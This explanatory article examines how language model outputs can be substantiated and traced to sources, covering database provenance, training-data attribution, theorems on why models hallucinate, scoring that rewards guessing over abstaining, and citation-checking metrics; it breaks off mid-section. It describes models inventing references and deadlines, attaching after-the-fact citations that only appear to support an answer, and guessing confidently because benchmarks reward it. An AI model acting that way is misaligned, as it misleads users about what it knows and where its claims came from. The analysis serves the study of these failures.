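# Hallucination and substantiation: how far AI outputs can be traced to their data

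## What it means to substantiate and to trace an AI output

Large language models produce false statements as fluently as true ones. A hallucination is a fluent, factual-sounding output that is false or that no relevant source supports. Substantiating an output means showing, for each factual claim in it, an identified source that supports the claim and is reliable enough for the purpose. Tracing an output means identifying the data and steps that actually produced it. Both are often called "attribution", which is unfortunate because a person can do either without doing the other.

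The core of a language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The function takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the function again until the answer is complete, without checking any facts.

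The weights get their values in training. A developer collects training data, which for a large model means an enormous amount of web text, books and computer code. A training procedure then compares the model's prediction at each point in that text with the token that came next, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After enough of these shifts, the model can complete a sentence about the capital of France without consulting a document. Parametric memory is what a model can state from its weights alone. The weights are a long list of numbers, none of which records which web page a fact came from.

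The context is the text a trained model receives when someone asks it a question. It includes the operator's instructions, the question and any accompanying documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system looks for documents relevant to the question and adds them to the context before the model answers. This doesn't change the model's weights, so a RAG answer can draw on the retrieved documents, on parametric memory or on both, and the reader sees a single stream of text in every case.

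*Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of tracing methods, writes the probability of an output as P(y | x, E, M, T, θ), where y is the output, x the user's input, E the external context such as retrieved documents, M the model, T the training data and θ the weights. Tracing y means finding out which parts of x, E, M, T and θ affected it. Most of the difficulty arises because the training data affects the output only through the weights.

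### Four questions about one statement

A statement is plausible if it reads as if it were true and well founded. A reader can judge this from the output alone, but not whether the statement is true, whether an identified source, read by itself, supports it, or whether that source produced it.

Suppose a model correctly outputs that the Moon is 3,475 kilometres across but cites a journal article that does not exist. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) note in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that early versions of ChatGPT, which had no search component, often generated broken links and made-up titles and authors. They consider these errors relatively easy to spot, since anyone who looks for the article will fail to find it. It would be a mistake to reject the figure as well, because a made-up reference does not show that the figure is wrong.

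Suppose a RAG system retrieves a web page on which somebody has swapped two digits, so that the Moon measures 3,745 kilometres. The model copies the number and cites the page. The page exists, supports the statement and is where the number came from, but the number is wrong. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) write in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that a fact-checker may take a supported statement as true if the pool of sources is up to date, trustworthy and free of contradictions. The open web meets none of these conditions, so a substantiated output needs a source that both supports it and gives someone reason to rely on it.

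In a third case, the model answers correctly from parametric memory without a citation, and an editor later finds the same figure in a fact sheet published after the model's training ended. The editor has substantiated the statement, but the fact sheet cannot have contributed to it. Some systems automate the editor's job by generating an answer and then searching for supporting documents. Wallat and colleagues call the citations from such systems unfaithful by design because the search comes after the answer, but the documents may still be excellent evidence.

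The hardest case to detect is one in which the answer and its citation both look right. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany with two documents in its context. Document 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and document 2 is about Berlin's nightlife. If the model answers "Berlin" and cites document 2, a careful reader will catch the error. If it cites document 1, it may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have had the answer in parametric memory and attached a document that happened to agree. The second process is post-rationalisation, and it produces the same output as the first.

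They define a citation as faithful if it meets three conditions: the system retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. An evaluator can test the second condition with the text and the document alone. Testing the third requires some access to the process, even if only the ability to run the model again with a changed context.

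The same separation appears in research on human choices. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) considers language models that predict what a person will choose and then supply a psychological reason for it. A system that predicts well and then writes a persuasive reason would score well on accuracy and readability, but neither score would show that the reason was the person's own. The paper is about explaining people, so it is only a parallel, but its statement that "plausibility is not source tracking" applies with little adjustment to a model's citations.

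### Pump 14

In this invented example, a factory uses a maintenance assistant, a language model with RAG over the company's files. An engineer asks what pump 14 needs. The search system retrieves a page of the pump manual and a table of sensor readings, and the model outputs: "Replace the seal on pump 14 within 30 days." The manual's rule is to replace the seal on any pump that vibrates at more than 7 mm/s. The table lists pump 14 at 7.8 mm/s. No document in the company's files mentions 30 days.

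Anyone assessing the sentence must first split it into parts. Worledge and colleagues allow the unit of attribution to be any span of the output, down to a single clause, so different sources can support different clauses of one sentence. "Replace the seal on pump 14" is supported only by the manual page and the sensor table together, because the manual page does not mention pump 14 and the sensor table does not mention seals.

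"Within 30 days" is the only part of the sentence that the engineer would put in a calendar, and the documents do not support it. The deadline is plausible, since maintenance notices often include one like it, but whether it is good advice depends on how long the seal will last, which we don't know. It is a closed-domain hallucination, meaning content that the source text in the context does not support, whether or not it is true.

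The supported half may be unreliable too. Training data for a large model contains a lot of writing about pumps, and the model may have a strong tendency to recommend a new seal whenever a question concerns pump vibration. In that case, neither the manual's threshold nor the reading of 7.8 mm/s influenced today's advice, even though they support it. If pump 14 read 5.2 mm/s next month, the assistant would give the same advice and it would be wrong. Substantiation covers only the current output. A trace is useful in practice because knowing what produced that output gives some grounds for predicting the next one.

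### A complete trace: the database query

Provenance is a record of where information came from and what happened to it on the way. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2019) describes provenance methods as recording the nature and flow of data and the contexts in which systems process it. Database researchers have worked on provenance for decades, and they have a full account of it for one kind of system. That account defines what a complete trace would be.

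The manual's rules and the sensor readings can go in two tables. The first, `limits`, has a row for each rule. The bearing rule is included to give the query something to reject.

| row | part | max_vibration | action |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | seal | 7.0 | replace seal |
| m2 | bearing | 9.0 | replace bearing |

The second, `readings`, has a row for each pump.

| row | pump | vibration |
|---|---|---|
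| r1 | 12 | 4.1 |
| r2 | 14 | 7.8 |
| r3 | 15 | 5.6 |

An engineer can then ask which pumps need which action:

```
SELECT readings.pump, limits.action
FROM readings, limits
WHERE readings.vibration > limits.max_vibration
```

The database pairs every reading with every limit, which makes six pairs, and keeps those in which the vibration exceeds the limit. Only r2 with m1 passes, because 7.8 is more than 7.0 and less than 9.0. The database then copies the pump number and the action from that pair, which gives a single row: 14, replace seal.

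*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two good answers to the question of which data a row in a query result came from. Why-provenance identifies the source data that influenced the row's existence. Where-provenance identifies the locations from which the query extracted the row's values. The definitions here follow a later survey, *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009).

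Why-provenance starts from the notion of a witness, a set of source rows sufficient to put the result row in the output. The set {m1, r2} is a witness because the query still returns pump 14 when the other three rows are deleted. The set {m1, r2, r3} is also a witness, although r3 is unnecessary. Of the 32 possible subsets of the five rows, exactly eight are witnesses, the ones that contain both m1 and r2. The full set of five rows is one of them. The whole database is always a witness for a result, but citing it doesn't help anyone.

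A witness, a set of rows that suffices for a result, is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also a witness. Here, {m1, r2} is the only minimal witness. Why-provenance is a collection of witnesses that the database can compute efficiently from the query. Depending on how the query is phrased, this collection can include a few witnesses that are larger than necessary, but the minimal ones stay the same.

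An output can have several minimal witnesses. If a row r4 held a second reading for pump 14, say 8.1 mm/s, the minimal witnesses would be {m1, r2} and {m1, r4}, because either reading would be enough. In the notation that Cheney and colleagues discuss as how-provenance, this is m1·r2 + m1·r4, with multiplication for rows that the query needs together and addition for alternatives.

Where-provenance traces values to single cells. The value 14 in the result came from the pump cell of row r2, and "replace seal" came from the action cell of row m1. Where-provenance leaves out the numbers 7.8 and 7.0 because the query copied neither into its output, even though the comparison between them determined the result. The two notions therefore differ in substance, since a cell can determine a result without its value appearing there. Where-provenance also depends on how the query is written. In an example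 from Cheney and colleagues, a travel agency's name appears in two tables, and two queries that always return identical results copy the name from different tables.

If the engineer adds a deadline column to the query, the database returns an error because neither table has one. The engineer could type the number 30 into the query, and it would appear in the output. But a value constructed in the query has no source cell, so the 30 would have empty where-provenance. An auditor could also see that the 30 was written in the query text.

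A complete trace of an output consists of the smallest sets of source items that are enough to produce it, the location each copied value came from, and the operation that turned the items into the output. Running the operation on any one of those sets alone must reproduce the output. A complete trace does not guarantee that the output is true. If the sensor on pump 14 has worked loose, the query still returns pump 14, but the trace shows the engineer that the one reading to check is in row r2.

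Cheney and colleagues distinguish two ways of obtaining a trace. An eager system records extra annotations while the query runs, which takes time and storage. A lazy system records nothing extra and works out the provenance on request from the source data, the output and the query. The lazy method fails if the source data is gone, as it would be if the factory overwrote its sensor table every night. ProvSQL, an extension to the PostgreSQL database system, offers eager tracking. Its documentation page *Where-Provenance* describes a setting that attaches to each output value the table, row and column it came from. The setting is off by default and, when on, adds overhead to every query.

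### Why a neural network has no such small set

A language model is a neural network, a function built from many layers of simple arithmetic on shared weights. In the simplest form of training, the developer starts from random weights θ₀ and processes the training data in batches b₁, b₂, up to b_N. After each batch the procedure computes a correction g, the direction in which to shift the weights, and applies a small multiple η of it. The final weights are

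θ_N = θ₀ − η·[ g(b₁, θ₀) + g(b₂, θ₁) + … + g(b_N, θ_{N−1}) ].

Each training batch adds a term to the sum that gives the final weights, θ_N. Each term depends on the weights at the time it is computed, and therefore on all earlier batches. For example, a batch of Italian recipes early in training very slightly changes the correction that a pump manual causes later. The model computes its outputs using θ_N, which does not store the terms separately.

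For a model, a witness for the output "replace the seal on pump 14 within 30 days" would be a subset of the training data such that a model trained on that subset alone gives the same output in the same context. The full training set qualifies, as the full database did. The database was easy to narrow down by removing rows that had no effect on the result, but testing each candidate subset of the training data requires a new training run. Worledge and colleagues consider even one retraining of a large model from scratch too expensive to be practical, and the number of subsets of just a thousand documents has 302 digits. Training also involves chance, so two runs on identical data can produce models that answer differently, and a subset can only be said to give the same output with some probability.

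Even if someone found a minimal set, it would have to contain enough text to teach a model English and how to follow a question and produce advice. It would probably be huge, and most of it would have nothing to do with pumps. "All of it" is literally true but useless as an answer to the question "which training data produced this sentence?"

This holds by default, with a qualification or two. If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, that passage is a far better candidate for the origin than the training data at large. The context is also much easier to test than the training data. It is often only a few pages, and an engineer can remove the manual page or change 7.8 to 5.2 and rerun the model in seconds. The rerun shows whether the advice depended on the page or the reading. If the advice stays the same, it must have some other origin, which the rerun does not identify.

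Pang and colleagues divide tracing methods by timing, much like the distinction between eager and lazy provenance. Some methods prepare in advance by putting markers into the data or the model, then look for them in the output. Others work backwards from an existing output. Working backwards gives an exact answer for databases as long as the source data survives, but for language models it produces a ranking of likely sources. Pang and colleagues describe these conclusions as "inherently probabilistic".

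### Two meanings of attribution

Two research communities worked on these problems separately and both used the word "attribution", but with different meanings. In natural language processing, attributing an output meant finding a source that supports it. In the study of how training shapes models, it meant finding the training examples that made the model more likely to produce it. Worledge and colleagues named the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution.

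Substantiating and tracing an output can both be described with one scheme. It consists of a span z of the output, a pool D of possible sources, and an evaluator v that scores how well a source s serves as an attribution for z. The attributions are the pairs (z, s) whose score v(z, s) reaches a chosen cutoff. Substantiating and tracing differ in the evaluator and pool they use.

A corroborative evaluator compares the content of an output with the content of a pool of documents. It can require an exact match of words, a valid paraphrase, or only that the statement follows from the source. The pool can contain any document, whether or not the model trained on it. Corroboration also doesn't depend on who or what produced the output. If a different model, or a person, produced the sentence "the Moon is 3,475 kilometres across", the same documents would corroborate it.

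A contributive evaluator considers only training data as possible sources, and it scores each source by what would change if the developer had trained the same model without it. Worledge and colleagues consider two things that might change. One is the loss, which existing estimation methods use and which is higher when the model gives the output a lower probability. The other is the meaning of the answer, which they propose as a better target. Judged by meaning, a document contributed if removing it changed "3,475 kilometres" to "at least 3,000 kilometres". It did not contribute if the answer became "3,475,000 metres", because that is the same diameter in other units. The loss could still change a lot in the second case.

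Under this definition, sources that duplicate one another can all score zero. Thousands of web pages give the Moon's diameter, and a model trained without any one of them would almost certainly give the same answer. Each page therefore scores zero on the meaning-based measure, although the model learned the figure only from those pages. Similarly, the database result for pump 14 stands if either r2 or r4 is deleted alone. The list of minimal witnesses includes both readings, but a test that removes one source at a time credits neither. Removing sources in groups would help, though there are many more groups to try.

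The contributive definition covers only training data, so it leaves out the documents retrieved in RAG. In the pump example, the two documents in the context are the most obvious possible causes of the output. The causal condition in Wallat and colleagues' definition of a faithful citation applies the same kind of test to retrieved documents.

For the database query, the corroborative and contributive answers are the same, because rows m1 and r2 both support the result and produced it. For a language model the two answers need not be the same, and some tasks call for both. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who uses a model to draft a rental contract. The lawyer needs current local law to corroborate the clauses, and that law may well come from a repository that is updated more often than the model. The lawyer may also want to know which training documents the wording comes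 from, in case the draft has borrowed from contracts written for another state.

The 30-day deadline shows how much the answers can differ. No file in the factory corroborates the deadline, so its set of corroborative attributions is empty. But something caused the assistant to produce it, perhaps thousands of maintenance notices in the training data or an operator instruction to include a due date. A developer who wants to stop the assistant from inventing deadlines has to find that cause, and even a thorough search for supporting documents will not find it.

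## How a language model comes to state what no source supports

The maintenance assistant generated its 30-day deadline one token at a time, like the rest of the sentence. At each step the network computes a score sᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities using P(i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). Every probability is above zero, and they sum to 1. The software then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

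The probabilities in this table are invented, and each number counts as one token to keep things simple.

| Text so far | Most probable next tokens |
|---|---|
| Replace the seal on pump 14 | "." 0.55, "within" 0.30 |
| Replace the seal on pump 14 within | "30" 0.45, "14" 0.20, "7" 0.15 |
| Replace the seal on pump 14 within 30 | "days" 0.97 |
| The diameter of the Moon in kilometres is | "3,475" 0.93 |

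The most likely continuation after "pump 14" is a full stop, which would leave the sentence with no unsupported claim. But a random draw picks "within" three times in ten. After that word, almost every fluent continuation is a length of time, so the assistant will output some deadline whatever the company's files contain. About one in eight engineers who ask the question will get the deadline "within 30 days" (0.30 × 0.45 × 0.97, or about 13%).

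The model produces the Moon's diameter the same way. That figure is reliable because the training data repeats it so often that training moved nearly all of the probability onto one number. Retrieval only adds to the text at the start of the loop and doesn't change the token steps.

The probability a model gives a word reflects only how similar text usually continues, so a high probability doesn't show that a statement is true. If maintenance notices in the training data almost always allow 30 days, "30" might have a probability of 0.95 here even though the factory's files contain no deadline.

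### Errors from error-free training data

Falsehoods in the training data are an obvious cause of false outputs. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that errors would occur even if every sentence in the training data were true. Their result concerns base models, which have finished pretraining, the first stage of training on general text, but have not yet been adjusted for use as assistants.

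The proof compares producing valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. It assumes a finite set of plausible strings, divided into valid strings, V, and errors, E, and training text that contains only valid strings. The model gives each string x a probability p̂(x), and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to strings in E.

Now build a test for a judge. Half of the test items come from the valid text, and the other half are errors picked uniformly from E. The model can serve as the judge if an examiner counts x as "judged valid" whenever p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Let err_iiv (for "Is-It-Valid") be the share of items that this judge gets wrong. Then

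err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, is the absolute difference between the probability that the model gives to all strings above the threshold and the share of the training text that those strings make up. It is a weak measure of calibration.

If the judge wrongly accepts a fraction a of the errors, the model produces those strings with a total probability of at least a, because each has a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|. If the judge also wrongly rejects valid strings that make up a fraction b of the training text, the model must put a probability of at least b − δ on strings at or below the threshold. Valid strings can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, because there are |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be on errors. Adding the two error probabilities gives err ≥ a + b − |V|/|E| − δ, and a + b equals 2·err_iiv because errors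 and valid strings each make up half of the test.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small because, if δ were large, simply scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down by a common factor would lower the training loss.

For a question about one person's birthday, for example, the right date and "I don't know" are valid answers and the other 364 dates are errors. The middle term of the bound is therefore 2/364, or about half a percentage point. If the judge gets 10% of its items wrong, a calibrated model must err at least 19% of the time.

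Whatever makes it hard for a model to tell correct statements from incorrect ones therefore also makes it hard to produce correct ones. Spelling follows regular patterns, and models rarely misspell. Counting letters is harder for some models because they receive tokens instead of letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning first, spelled out the word and correctly answered 1. Birthdays follow no pattern. When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January on three attempts, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

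For facts of the last kind there is a second theorem. It assumes that every question has one right answer, picked at random and independently of all the others, so that nothing about one person's birthday helps with another's. It also assumes that users ask questions with the same frequencies as the training data does. Let N be the number of training examples and sr the singleton rate, the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%,

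err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c. Kalai and colleagues put it as a rule of thumb: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of them wrong. The correction terms matter for smaller collections. With a million examples and δ = 0 the guaranteed floor is only about 8%, and it takes a hundred million to bring it to 18%.

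Facts seen once in training set the floor on errors because their share estimates how often users will ask about something absent from the training data. If one training example is set aside at random, the chance that the remaining examples don't contain its question is the singleton rate, the share of examples whose question appears only once. A user's next question is in nearly the same position as the example set aside, so the same rate applies approximately. This is called the Good–Turing estimate. A model could therefore recall every singleton perfectly and still make errors on the unseen questions.

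Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), for a setting that did not include prompts or "I don't know" answers. In the newer version, the lower bound holds even when the training data contains many such answers.

The remaining life of the seal on pump 14 is an extreme case of an unseen fact. The factory's questions also differ from the training data, so the second assumption fails. The authors expect this to raise error rates.

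### Why guessing survives later training

Users rarely interact with a base model. After pretraining, developers adjust the model with examples and rewards, partly to reduce false outputs. This post-training teaches models to abstain to some extent, but Kalai and colleagues argue that grading discourages abstention.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, and "I don't know" scores 0. Any guess with a chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining.

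If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − L(1 − p), which is positive only if p > L/(1 + L). With L = 3, the threshold is 75%. A guess at 10% confidence then has an expected score of 0.1 − 2.7 = −2.6, while one at 80% confidence has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

On a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy, a model that guesses can beat one that abstains. Two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 10% chance of guessing right on each of the other 40. The first abstains on those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 4 right and 36 wrong on average, and scores 64. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, the second model would score 64 − 108 = −44. A developer who chooses by accuracy alone would therefore choose the model that gives 36 false answers.

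Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank an abstention below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

The same four researchers published a revised argument and an experiment in *Nature*. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes "open rubrics", which put the scoring rule in the question so that a model can adjust to it. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a simple fix in which the model answers twice, compares its answers, and abstains if they disagree.

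Without a stated rubric, the fix reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models, so a developer watching accuracy would reject it. With the rubric in the question, the fix improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, the second step chose the better of the two answers, since there was no reason to abstain. Without the fix, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the question stated the penalty for an error. A program that always printed "I don't know" would have scored higher.

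Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as stylised, and say it used default settings and was not meant as a fair comparison between models. The experiment supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage a known remedy, but it does not show whether models trained under open rubrics would hallucinate less. Testing that would require training runs under both kinds of grading. The negative scores suggest that stating the penalty is not enough alone. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations but says they set the wrong incentives.

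### What the impossibility theorems assume

Several papers say in their titles that hallucination is "inevitable" or that models "must" hallucinate. The weakest version of this claim follows from the formula at the start of this section, because if every token has a probability above zero, so does every false sentence. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* makes this point only briefly, because what matters is how often a model produces false sentences, and one with a probability of one in a trillion will almost never appear.

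The lower bounds on the rate depend on calibration. A model that outputs "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. The theorem accounts for this through δ, which for such a model is as large as the share of training examples that do give an answer. Kalai and colleagues offer a more useful counterexample, a system which combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Post-training can make a model less calibrated, as it did in OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4. A system that avoids errors by saying "I don't know" answers fewer questions.

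*Innovation* (2026) works within Kalai and Vempala's framework and finds that innovation and hallucination are nearly equivalent. Under their regularity assumptions, a model that innovates, which roughly means producing statements absent from its training data, will with high probability also hallucinate. A model that only repeats its training data avoids hallucination, as would a search engine. The paper leaves open the possibility that enough training text would eliminate hallucination.

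Other theorems come from the theory of computation. The best-known example, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli's *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), relies on a diagonal argument. If we list all possible models as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and all possible questions as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on, we can define the true answer to each question qᵢ as something other than what model hᵢ outputs. Every model is then wrong at least once. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds limits from finite capacity and finite samples, and concludes that some baseline rate of hallucination is guaranteed.

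The diagonal argument is valid, but it proves less than the word "inevitable" suggests. It counts any output that differs from the designated truth as a hallucination, so "I don't know" is an error. If abstaining counts as acceptable, the argument doesn't apply to a model that always abstains. The argument also doesn't limit how often a model errs, because the questions it constructs may be ones that nobody asks. A paper by Suzuki and colleagues, cited in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), replies in its title that hallucinations "are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible".

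Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, treat remembering random facts with limited memory as a membership test, in which a system must separate a few true claims from a vast number of plausible falsehoods. Bloom filters, long used for such tests, store a set in much less space than a full list would take, but accept some non-members. The classical lower bound for a filter that never rejects a true member is log₂(1/ε) bits per item, where ε is the fraction of non-members it accepts. At this bound, ten bits per fact gives an ε of about 1 in 1,000. If there are 10,000 plausible falsehoods for every fact, the filter accepts about ten falsehoods for each truth it stores.

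Guo and Li prove a related theorem for systems that output degrees of confidence. Even with perfect data and optimal training, the most memory-efficient strategy gives high confidence to some non-facts. The theorem allows a model to abstain, but abstaining wastes memory that could have been used for more facts. The theorem therefore explains why an optimised model would make confident errors, but it does not show that a designer must accept them.

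Retrieval weakens some of these results but not others. In Kalai and colleagues' theorem, the retrieved text is part of the question, and a page that contains the answer makes a valid response easy to recognise, so the lower bound on the error rate falls. Guo and Li's theorem applies to a fixed memory budget, and a document store adds memory. The diagonal argument still applies, because a model with a fixed library is still a program that turns questions into answers. The grading incentive also remains. Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy scores reward guessing whenever the search fails to find a clear answer.

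Retrieval did not prevent the invented deadline, but no theorem compelled it either, because the assistant could have stopped after "pump 14".

### Known names and suppressed refusals

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some internal signal that separates what it can recall from what it can't. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) reports such a signal, found using sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a small number of active "features", many of which match recognisable concepts. Some features respond to whether the model can recall facts about a named entity. By strengthening these features, the researchers could make a model refuse questions about well-known entities, or invent attributes for unknown ones where it would otherwise have refused. The autoencoders came from the base model, yet the features also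 controlled refusals in the chat version, which suggests that post-training reused a mechanism built during pretraining.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic then traced a fuller circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They built a replacement model, an approximate copy in which 30 million features stand in for part of the original network. They used it to draw attribution graphs, which show which features activated or suppressed which others on the way to an output. To test the graphs, they changed the features in the original model.

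"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" uses an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, as its main example. Used as a base model, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The assistant version apologised and said it could find no record of him. According to the paper's attribution graph, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default in any conversation with a user, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress that group, and the model answers "Basketball".

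The interventions were mostly consistent with this explanation. When the researchers activated the known-entity features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, which in some runs was chess. When they inhibited the "known answer" features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes expressed uncertainty with words such as "Underspecified".

One spontaneous error is consistent with this circuit. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. The known-entity features had responded weakly to Karpathy's name, although the question was about his papers, and inhibiting them strongly enough made the model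 refuse.

The invented deadline may have a similar origin. Pumps, seals and maintenance notices are familiar topics, and that familiarity could suppress a refusal even though the lifetime of this particular seal is unknown. This is a guess by analogy from a single example, the Karpathy case.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. The replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly. It also copies the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, without explaining them. The interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan. The researchers infer that they have found only part of the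 mechanism.

Even a complete circuit would trace only the computation within the weights. It could show that Karpathy's name suppressed a refusal and that features for deep learning then favoured a famous title, but it would not identify the web pages that gave the weights those tendencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, treats circuit discovery and training data attribution as separate groups of methods. An engineer who wants to know which maintenance notices led a model to state "30 days" needs training data attribution.

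### How often current models answer falsely

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) is one of the few prominent benchmarks that penalize wrong answers. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and its factual questions cover fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. That amounts to L = 1, or a confidence threshold of 50%.

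Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, has the highest accuracy at 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that about 22% of its responses were wrong and about 10% were partial answers or abstentions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. Combined with its published hallucination rate of 11%, that score implies that about 59% of its responses were right, a little under 5% were wrong, and more than a third were partial answers or abstentions. Because Gemini gave far fewer wrong answers, a heavier penalty would widen its lead. If each wrong answer had carried a penalty of 3 instead of 1, the scores would be about 45 for Gemini and 2 for Claude.

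The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread because it divides wrong answers by all responses that were not right, including abstentions, rather than by all responses. Claude Fable 5.1's rate works out at about 69%, although only 22% of its responses were false. A model can also get a very low rate by declining nearly every question. On the previous edition of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the current edition, 4%, but is not in the top three on net score, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

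When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis (2025) reported was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The questions have changed since, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the best models now abstain much more reliably. Progress has been uneven. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but a net score of only 20, which means that about 37% of its answers were wrong.

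Models fabricate answers far more often when the question contains a false assumption. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on 270 programming prompts designed to invite such errors, for example by asking for code that uses a software package that does not exist. On prompts about nonexistent packages in npm, the main collection of JavaScript software, the models fabricated an answer 94% of the time. The rate was 63% for Python packages and 33% for Java interfaces. The five largest models had lower rates of 87%, 50% and 15%. Eleven prompts misled all 17 models, and only ten misled none. Because the researchers designed the prompts to mislead, these are not error rates for everyday programming, but a user who misremembers a package's name can make the same kind of false assumption.

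## Whether a cited source supports the statement

Many AI systems attach citations to their answers so that readers can check each claim against its source. Researchers have automated this check, mostly in the same way. Software splits an answer into claims and fetches the passage cited for each one. A second model then tests whether the passage implies the claim (an entailment test). The answer's score is the share of its claims that pass.

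### The "according to" test

The usual standard for support comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, by Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google (2021). Under this standard, a statement s is "attributable to identified sources" (AIS) if the system supplies a source P with it and an ordinary reader would affirm "According to P, s". The evaluator chooses how confident the reader has to be.

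Their main example uses a Wikipedia paragraph about George Harrison that gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of his first solo album, November 1968. The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes the test because a reader can calculate his age from the two dates, even though the paragraph doesn't state it.

An evaluator can't test "He was 25 years old" as it stands, because its meaning depends on the conversation before it. The evaluator first has to expand it into a full statement about Harrison and the album. Annotators therefore work in two stages, judging first whether they can interpret the output and then whether the source supports it. The first stage is hard when an answer attaches citations to single words. Wallat and colleagues give the example of an answer about a character in a coma, in which the word "novel" has two citations of its own.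 It is unclear what claim about the novel those documents should support.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues turned this standard into an automatic benchmark called ALCE in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023). A later survey, *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), counted nine studies that reused it. ALCE treats each sentence of an answer as one statement and allows up to three citations per statement, each to a passage of about 100 words. An entailment model outputs 1 if a passage implies a statement and 0 if it doesn't.

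Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. A statement has full support if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, imply it.

Citation precision measures what fraction of an answer's citations are useful. A citation c for a statement s is irrelevant if c does not support s alone (φ(c, s) = 0) and the other citations for s support it without c (φ(the other citations for s, s) = 1). A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and it is not irrelevant. The answer's precision is the average score of its citations.

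The maintenance assistant from the pump example might have given its reasons in three sentences, with a citation for each.

| Statement | Cited source | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The vibration limit for a seal is 7 mm/s. | manual page | yes |
| Pump 14 vibrates at 7.8 mm/s. | sensor table | yes |
| Replace the seal on pump 14 within 30 days. | manual page | no |

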